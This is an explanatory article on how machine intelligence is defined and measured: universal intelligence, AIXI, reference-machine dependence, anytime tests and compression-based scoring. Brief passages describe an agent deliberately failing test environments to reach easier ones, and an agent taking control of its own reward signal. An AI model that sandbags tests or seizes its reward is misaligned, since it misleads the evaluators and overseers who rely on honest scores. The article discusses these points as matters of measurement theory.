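# How intelligence in AI systems is defined and measured, and whether capability settles a system's value

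## What is meant by an AI system's intelligence, capability and value

Machine intelligence, the intelligence of computer systems, has no agreed definition. AI researchers have used the term for success at reaching goals, accurate prediction, having a good internal picture of how the world works, and learning a lot from a little experience. Each definition suggests its own tests, and one system can score near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. Whether doing well makes a system good to have is a separate question. People easily confuse it with the question of what intelligence is, because "intelligent" is praise in ordinary speech.

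WeatherNext, for example, is an AI model that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict how it will develop over the next 15 days. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a test on the tropical cyclones of 2023 and 2024 in which the model's three-day forecasts were on average about as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted a path toward the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

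The forecast errors establish the system's capability, which means what it can do under stated test conditions. They are also relevant to whether the system is intelligent and whether it is good to have, but they don't settle either question. A system's value is how good it is that the system exists and that people use it, and anyone who makes a claim about value should give a standard for judging it.

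### Acting, predicting, modelling

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and sorts them by who wrote them. Sorting them by content is more useful here, and much of the list then falls into three families, though some definitions fit only loosely.

One family of definitions is about action. It includes Legg and Hutter's own, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is a system that acts, and its environment is the world it acts on. For a chess program, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent did, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far.

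*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses rewards rather than instructions, an idea taken from animal experiments. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so the experimenter rewards the right behaviour with food, and a machine may be no better at following an explanation. Legg and Hutter admit that this makes a low score ambiguous, because the agent may have been unable to do the task or may never have worked out what it was. Their formula for intelligence adds up an agent's success across many environments, so a program that wins at chess and can do nothing else earns little credit. They point out that a computer can play chess, once seen as a mark of high intelligence, largely by brute-force search.

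The second family of definitions is about prediction. It is surprisingly small in the 2007 collection, where no definition contains the word "predict". The closest is R. W. Young's, which describes intelligence as the faculty that perceives order in a situation "previously considered disordered". Someone who has found the order in a sequence can usually say what comes next. Intelligence tests already involved prediction. In Raven's matrices, a standard test, the examinee sees a short series of shapes and picks the one that continues it.

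By 2026 prediction had become a leading candidate for the definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and rates the predictive one highly, because a tester can check a prediction against what happened. But Chen objects that weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent under this definition, and that two people who both foresee rain would count as equally intelligent even if only one of them takes an umbrella. Chen therefore adds a second requirement, the ability to benefit from one's predictions. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas similarly defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, according to Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and argues that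 prediction alone satisfies none of five well-known definitions. WeatherNext would fail Chen's second requirement, because it only issues forecasts and leaves people to act on them.

Definitions in the third family define intelligence by what happens inside the system. The psychologist Jean Piaget's entry in the collection describes intelligence as fitting the data of experience into a framework and constantly revising that framework as new elements arrive. AI researchers would now call such a framework a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict it or plan in it. These definitions appeal because definitions by behaviour, as *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues, capture success without specifying what kind of internal organisation makes it intelligent rather than accidental.

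### Where the families disagree

The three families do not always pick out the same systems, so the choice between them is more than a matter of taste. Chess is the simplest example. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines in the world, so it does superbly at the action of winning games. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured how often Stockfish chose the move that a human player had made in an online game. It averaged between 38 and 40 percent, depending on the setting. Their own program, Maia-2, which they trained to predict human moves, reached 53 percent. The gap was narrower when the humans were masters, with about 45 percent for Stockfish's best setting and 54 percent for Maia-2, presumably because masters play more like engines.

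Nobody built Stockfish to predict people, so the comparison is unfair. It also exposes a gap in the predictive definition, which has to specify what the system should predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural-network design that was trained both to play strong chess and to predict human moves. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, the design added more than 100 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, and helped the engine beat Stockfish in tournaments. Trained to predict human moves, it became Maia-3, which was right 57.1 percent of the time on a test set where Maia-2 managed 52.0 percent. The training target, rather than the design, determined which definition each system satisfied.

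Prediction and modelling can also conflict in weather forecasting. Pangu-Weather is an AI weather model made up of four separate networks, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours respectively. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each network repeatedly on its own output. They counted a forecast as skilful for as long as its correlation with the real weather pattern stayed above 0.6. The 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days.

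Then they changed the starting conditions very slightly and tracked how the forecasts diverged. In physics-based weather models, tiny disturbances grow very rapidly, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. In the 24-hour network, small disturbances grow slowly and at the same rate whatever their size, so it lacks the butterfly effect. The 1-hour network, which forecasts poorly, behaves much more like the physics-based models.

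Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out the fastest and smallest motions of the air. A network can learn from such data how small motions affect large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. They tested the idea on a simplified artificial system whose equations they knew exactly. Networks that saw all of its scales reproduced the true error growth, and their forecasts were roughly seven times worse than those of networks that did not. They also trained a network on real weather data to "forecast" the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy the information it needs, but the network was skilful up to 6.5 days back.

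Anyone who wants a model of the atmosphere to get the spread of errors right will judge the 1-hour network better than the 24-hour one. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues decline to call its behaviour the real butterfly effect, and at the smallest scales it produces more variation than the data contain. One can defend the 24-hour network by arguing that every model leaves something out, and that this one leaves out what would have ruined the forecast. That defence has force, but it implicitly makes forecasting the test of a good model, in which case modelling is no longer a separate family.

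A fourth idea, learning efficiency, applies equally to a player, a predictor or a builder of models. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow's entry in the collection calls intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a learner turns its experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. WeatherNext learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. A rival that reached the same accuracy after 500 storms would get the same forecast score but would be far more intelligent on this definition. Chen objects that learning curves cross. One student may reach 90 percent mastery quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and overtakes, and the definition gives no obvious way to rank them. Children also learn better than adults in many studies, which would imply that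 people become less intelligent as they grow up.

### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. For example, the cyclones of 2023 and 2024 and a formula for the distance between forecast and actual track make a benchmark. A harness is the software around the model that controls what information the model receives, what is kept from earlier steps and what the model can use during a test. The harness can affect the results as much as the model does. An earlier study also ran all four Pangu-Weather networks, but its software used the 24-hour network for the longest steps and the others only to fill in the hours between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the butterfly-like behaviour by running the 1-hour network continuously, without retraining anything.

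A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists needed the term because nobody can check a trait like personality directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Distance in kilometres is a good measure of track error but, for the reasons above, a doubtful measure of intelligence. Professional exams have the same weakness. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that, in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half rested on a contested definition of the thing measured or on no definition at all.

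*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence. Generality here means how well a model performs on average over a wide pool of tasks, and how its success falls off as the tasks get harder. The paper shows that users do not reliably prefer models that score higher on abstract puzzles, which is a good reason to distrust the puzzles as a guide to everyday usefulness. But the proposal needs a representative sample of tasks, and somebody has to decide what the sample should represent. Legg and Hutter found the same difficulty in human tests, where the weight given to each ability affects the final score.

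### Three senses of value

"Good" is no clearer than "intelligent", and philosophers have spent longer on it. For AI systems three senses matter.

A system is useful if it serves someone's purpose. WeatherNext, for example, is useful to the US National Hurricane Center, which wants to warn people in time. A system that serves one person's purpose may harm someone else, so it helps to ask whose purpose is meant whenever a system is called useful.

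A system can also be good of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, following the philosopher Peter Geach, calls this the attributive use of "good". The word modifies the noun after it, so a good forecaster is good *as a forecaster*. A good lock pick is good in this sense no matter who uses it. Benchmark scores, when they are valid, mostly measure this kind of goodness.

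A thing can also be good in itself, apart from what it leads to. Thomas Hurka's essay on *value theory* (2014) describes a strict test for this, which is to imagine a universe that contains only that thing and ask whether that universe would be good. A universe with WeatherNext but no coasts, storms or people does not seem good, so whatever value the model has comes from its effects.

Critics of judging AI systems by capability also want to consider purpose, constraints and contestability. A system's purpose includes the use it is meant to serve and who chose that use. If an insurer bought the same forecasts and used them to cancel policies along the coast two days before each landfall, the forecasts would be just as accurate, but their purpose would be different. A constraint is a limit on how a system may pursue its purpose, such as a law against cancelling cover once a storm has formed.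 Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and get an answer that could reverse it, which a householder who lost her cover might or might not have. It also includes the ability to challenge the use of the system altogether.

The case for valuing AI systems mainly by their capability begins with the harm they could help prevent. Google DeepMind reports that cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in losses over the past 50 years, and an extra day of accurate warning is valuable on nearly any view of what matters. A more capable system is better at almost everything people want from it, most of which is ordinary and harmless. If an insurer abuses a forecast, the insurer is at fault, and the remedy is a rule about insurance. People with different values can also check a system's performance, whereas requiring them to agree on its purpose first may delay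 a useful tool. Dhar and colleagues lend this view some support when they call generality a sufficient foundation for evaluation, although they are writing about how to compare models, not whether the world is better for having them.

The critics answer that "better means" leaves out the ends, and that greater capability makes a bad use worse. The insurer in the example does more damage with an accurate forecast than with a poor one. Some philosophers add the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a system's goals could not be inferred from a high score. Branford and Kraft argue that the scores are not neutral, because benchmarks influence which systems laboratories build, favour the richest laboratories, and make AI seem like something users and policymakers cannot help to shape. Even in the hurricane case, forecasters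 at the National Hurricane Center still decide which models to trust for a given storm and how to blend them. The centre's Dan Brown warns in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. On the critics' account, much of WeatherNext's value comes from its use by a public body with a duty to warn, where named people are accountable for the warning.

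## Legg and Hutter's measure of success across many environments

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation. They call the quantity universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. Σ adds up the results for all environments, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

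### The terms of the formula

An environment is a rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually change its guess.

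Legg and Hutter want the set of environments to be as large as possible, but most conceivable environments have no finite description, and no computer could run them as a test. The formula therefore covers only computable environments, those whose probabilities a program could calculate. These can still include random events such as coin tosses. A program cannot produce a truly random series of tosses, but it only needs to calculate that each side has a probability of one half.

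A measure of total reward has to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle such cases by discounting, which makes each later reward count for a little less. But a discount of 5 percent a round gives the agent little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without an adjustable parameter, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The timing of rewards is then part of each environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

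K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but printing an irregular string of the same length generally takes a program about as long as the string. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the formula, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

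Some such weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite sum. Legg and Hutter base this particular weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for assuming the simplest explanation.

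*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument has a gap here, because whether simple explanations tend to be true is a question about the world, but the formula's weights make simple environments more common by stipulation.

Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment can have elaborate inner workings yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but easy. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because an agent looking for the right explanation has to choose among models of the whole environment, not only among strategies.

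The formula ranks some simple programs in a sensible order. Legg and Hutter describe a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. It takes that action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. This learner scores higher than an agent that always acts at random, and higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores highest of all.

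### Three environments and an ideal agent

To see how the weights work, suppose there were only three environments: a maze of 2 bits, a coin game of 3 bits and a card game of 5 bits (real environments would need many more bits). Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in each of the games. Agent B earns 0.3 in the maze and 0.9 in each of the games.

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.256, and Agent B scores 0.075 + 0.113 + 0.028 = 0.216. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, although B does far better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average (0.70 to A's 0.43).

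AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It starts with a degree of belief in every computable environment, proportional to that environment's weight in the formula. In the example, its degrees of belief in the maze, the coin game and the card game would be in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. After each observation, it lowers its belief in the environments that made the observation unlikely. It then considers every possible course of future events and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

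No agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, because AIXI maximises Υ. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not evidence that the measure is correct.

Nobody can compute Υ or build AIXI, because both weight each environment by its complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Finding that program would require trying all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. A researcher who finds a 500-bit program knows that the complexity is at most 500 bits, but usually cannot rule out a shorter program. Even if the weights were known, AIXI's calculation over all possible futures would be infeasible.

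Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity of any kind, which nobody can check completely. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests of it. The argument is good, provided the definition picks out a single ideal.

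### Dependence on the reference machine

K, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, depends on the reference machine, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language can take twenty in another. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. If a string's shortest program has a million bits, an extra 200 bits are negligible.

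The sum in Υ gives most of its weight to environments with short programs, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. A different but equally legitimate reference machine could give the coin game a slightly shorter program and the maze a slightly longer one, so that their complexities swap.

| Environment | Weight, machine 1 | Weight, machine 2 | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
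|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Coin game | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Card game | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Agent A's score** | **0.256** | **0.169** | | |
| **Agent B's score** | **0.216** | **0.291** | | |

Now B wins, by 0.291 to 0.169. Neither agent has changed, and neither has any environment.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction on the machines, the effect can be almost as large as possible.

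Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable policy, for instance "do nothing". They define a trap environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. Then they choose a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program. An AIXI built on that machine assigns the trap such a high probability that it does nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. Experience cannot lower that probability while the agent follows the policy, because the trap and the ordinary mixture produce exactly the same observations. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, where a prior is the set of beliefs an agent starts with.

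An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. The ordinary AIXI does equally badly on a measure weighted against it. For example, the measure could give 99 percent of its weight to an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent opens with AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever if it opens with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. For every computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also some reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

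The choice of reference machine matters less for pure prediction than for an agent. When a system predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the system sees the next bit whatever it predicted and can learn from its mistakes. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour very well but may never learn what reward it would have received by behaving differently.

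Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, meets a weaker standard of optimality, which is that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy forever for choosing a different action from the rival's, so this standard does not distinguish AIXI. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

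Leike and Hutter consider the rigged machines unnatural, but ruling them out requires an exact definition of a natural machine, and nobody has managed to give one. Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal machines simulate one another, giving more weight to shorter translators, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open how to choose the standard.

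Requiring short translators might not exclude the bad machines. Suppose the dogmatic agent abandons its favoured policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Under Leike and Hutter's bounds, programs for the ordinary machine then need at most ten extra bits on the rigged one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, which is very low for a policy such as "do nothing".

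Another response is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration to AIXI eases the problem, for example by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent will eventually test the dogma. But BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine, must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. Exploration also leaves the measure unchanged, so a tester with a badly chosen reference machine will still give the top score to the wrong policy.

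### Two attempts at a usable test

A more modest reply is to pick one reasonable machine and see whether the results make sense. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and generated environments by stringing symbols together at random until the program ended. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being generated, so the sampling applies the weights without anyone having to calculate K. They also dropped the limit on total reward. Each trial ran for a fixed number of rounds, and each round gave a reward between −100 and +100.

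Because some programs run forever, Legg and Veness discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a single round. About 90 percent stayed within the limit. An agent's score, its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sampled environments. They used 10,000 samples in each test, except for the slowest agent.

With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes did better, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation, did better still. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. It learns slowly, so it lost first place in shorter trials, while the order of the others stayed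 the same. The best agent therefore depended on how long the test lasted.

Legg and Veness then made small changes to the machine. They changed the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order in which it wrote rewards and observations, and raised the limit on computation. The results were qualitatively the same each time, which is decent evidence that the score doesn't depend on trivial details of BF. It doesn't show that two quite different natural machines would give similar results, and Legg and Veness say that BF was the only machine they had tried. The results also aren't an independent check on the measure, since "sensible" here means that the ranking matched what the researchers already believed about the agents.

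Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, thought sampling alone would not make a good test. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95 percent of the weight in the 2007 formula, so a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly. BF was less extreme than that, as a good share of its environments ran to 20 symbols or more. Many simple environments also fail to distinguish between agents, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. When rewards are bounded, most of the total tends to go to the first few actions, which favours hasty agents.

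Their own test therefore uses only environments in which the agent can always change its reward within a set number of actions. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. They replace K with a computable measure, the length of the program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond.

In one of their examples, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid with two objects called Good and Evil, which follow fixed repeating paths. The agent's reward rises as it gets closer to Good and falls as it gets closer to Evil. An agent that wanders until it lands on Good and then copies Good's movements will soon earn close to the maximum reward.

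The test is "anytime" because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which improves with longer testing. It begins with an environment of the lowest complexity and allows the agent one microsecond there. The time limit then grows by half with each new environment, and the level of complexity rises or falls with the reward. An agent at level 8 that earns 0.5 goes up to level 10, and one that earns −0.5 goes down to level 6. The final score is the average reward over all environments. An agent could try to fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but a larger drop requires a larger loss, which lowers its average.

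Because the time limit starts so low, the test can suit a fast program or a slow animal, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance which one is taking it. The limit rises above one second only after about 35 environments, and a human would score zero in nearly all of those. Speed therefore matters a great deal in a short test and less in a long one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give a version that counts steps rather than seconds.

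Researchers disagree about whether speed should count at all in measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe answer that if time is ignored, a program that blindly searches through every possibility could count as intelligent, and building an intelligent machine would look much easier than it is. The rat example does not fully answer this objection, because it concerns brain size rather than how long an answer takes.

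The 2010 paper reported no trials and used invented scores to show how the test should behave. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues then tried a simplified prototype on people and on Q-learning. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and the rewarding and punishing states followed a fixed random path. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing a description of each environment with gzip, a file-compression program. The humans did no better than a simple version of Q-learning.

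Almost nobody would conclude that Q-learning, little more than a table of running averages, was as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people. The comparison was also loose, since the humans and the program took different versions of the test, according to *Keeping tabs on Skynet* (2011). Still, the result is awkward for the whole approach. Researchers wanted a universal test partly because ordinary IQ tests fail on machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well on IQ tests as people do. A test free of human content avoided that problem but may also have left out much of what people are good at. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans might score lower than some learning algorithms,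 because human brains are specialised for human senses.

### Where the reward comes from

All of these tests score agents by reward, and one can object that intelligence need not involve reward. A person who understands a great deal but wants very little may still be intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but reply that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence.

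That seems too strong, because a tester can check a system's predictions whether or not the system has a goal. The researcher David Gamez has proposed a measure based on prediction that needs no reward. Legg and Hutter could answer that marking predictions right or wrong is itself a kind of reward. They also hold that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator", because an agent has to explore, plan and live with the results of its actions. This is a good argument for testing action as well as prediction, but the spectator's insight still looks a lot like intelligence.

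An agent with goals of its own scores even worse under the formula. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that makes the same kind of calculation but minimizes reward instead of maximizing it. It gets the lowest score of any agent, although reversing the sign on its rewards would turn it into AIXI. Υ therefore measures skill at obtaining the reward that the tester has chosen, and a highly capable agent that pursues something else may score poorly.

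Legg and Hutter treat the reward as part of the environment, outside the agent's control. They admit that this is a simplification. In humans the signal arises within the body, as when touching something hot causes pain, and a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the world. They put the reward in the environment because a perfect agent that controlled its own reward would set it to the maximum and leave it there, which they compare to taking drugs.

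The formula has no term for whether a goal is worth pursuing. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's grid, "Good" and "Evil" are just names for the objects that raise and lower the reward, and a tester could swap them without making the test less valid. Legg and Veness similarly ran each environment program twice, once with the rewards as generated and once with every reward multiplied by −1, so that an action worth +100 in one run was worth −100 in the other. This made their estimates more precise and gave an agent acting at random an average score of zero. An agent could do well overall only by learning which actions were rewarded in each run and taking them. Having better goals doesn't raise an agent's score on this measure, though some philosophers think that goals themselves can be more or less reasonable.

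## Scoring intelligence by prediction and compression

Scoring predictions requires only a record of what happened, not a reward or a goal, which avoids much of the trouble with universal intelligence. The usual score is log loss, the number of bits a predictor needs to encode the outcome. If the predictor gave the outcome a probability of p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000.

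Suppose a model predicts a text one symbol at a time, and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three symbols that actually come next. Its total log loss is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A predictor that assigns equal probability to 16 possible symbols has a log loss of 4 bits per symbol, or 12 bits in total.

Log loss also penalizes overconfidence. If a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a predictor that gives heads a 70 percent chance has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss. A predictor that says 50 percent averages 1 bit, and one that says 90 percent averages 1.10 bits, which is worse than treating heads and tails as equally likely.

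### From a forecast to a smaller file

These are the same bits that a file takes up on a disk. Arithmetic coding turns any such predictor into a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks a file so that the exact original can be recovered. It starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that came next, divides that part for the following symbol, and so on. In the three-symbol example, the range shrinks to 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64 of its original width. The compressed file is a binary number of about 6 bits that identifies the final range. A decoder with the same model recovers the symbols by repeating the divisions and finding which part contains the number each time.

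The overhead is only a bit or two for the whole message, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues demonstrated with gzip in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They compressed the data so far with each possible next symbol appended, and halved a symbol's probability for each extra bit it added to the compressed length. Developers train language models to minimise log loss, so they have in effect been training compressors.

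In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor, which averages the predictions of every program in a chosen language and gives shorter programs more weight, just as universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight. Its total log loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any one program by at most that program's length. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence well, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits higher, however long the sequence is.

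Like AIXI, this predictor is uncomputable. A variant by Leonid Levin also counts a program's running time, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test does, so a search can in principle find the program. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies these ideas to series puzzles like those in IQ tests. It gives the maximum search time as the program's running time multiplied by 2 to the power of its length in bits, which is about 10²¹ steps for a 60-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps.

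Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006 as a competition to compress Wikipedia text. According to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), the prize rests on the premise that the ability to compress information is equivalent to intelligence. It has a fund of €500,000 and rewards people who compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006, the most. The size of the decompressing program counts toward an entry's total, since otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text inside the program.

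### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress enwik9 and equally large collections of greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also trained small models on a tenth of the Wikipedia file. They fed the models pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional programs worked on the whole file at once. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

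| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with model size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The abstract lists Chinchilla at 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech, both lower than in the paper's results table. Chinchilla compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC on either set of figures.

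Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its score there is less impressive than it looks. The images and speech are the better test, because Chinchilla had learned almost entirely from text. Delétang and colleagues attribute its success on them to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the material just seen without further training. The small model had almost none of this ability. It compressed Wikipedia well but made the images and speech more than twice as large.

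The last column is a problem for equating compression with intelligence. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so counting the model makes the "compressed" gigabyte about 140 times larger than the original. The model's size would stop mattering with enough data, but Delétang and colleagues estimate that this would take terabytes. For any fixed amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save.

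One could instead count the training script, which is short, and have the decoder retrain the model as it decodes. This is very slow but gives large networks a much better score. The right method depends on what one wants to measure. Counting the parameters holds everything the model learned beforehand against its score, while ignoring them treats that learning as part of the ability being measured.

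Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether better compressors also do better on benchmarks. They tested 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of related text, from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers respectively. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured log loss in bits per character because different models divide text into units of different sizes.

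The average benchmark score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and models' scores differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points on average. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. Three million characters were enough for a stable result.

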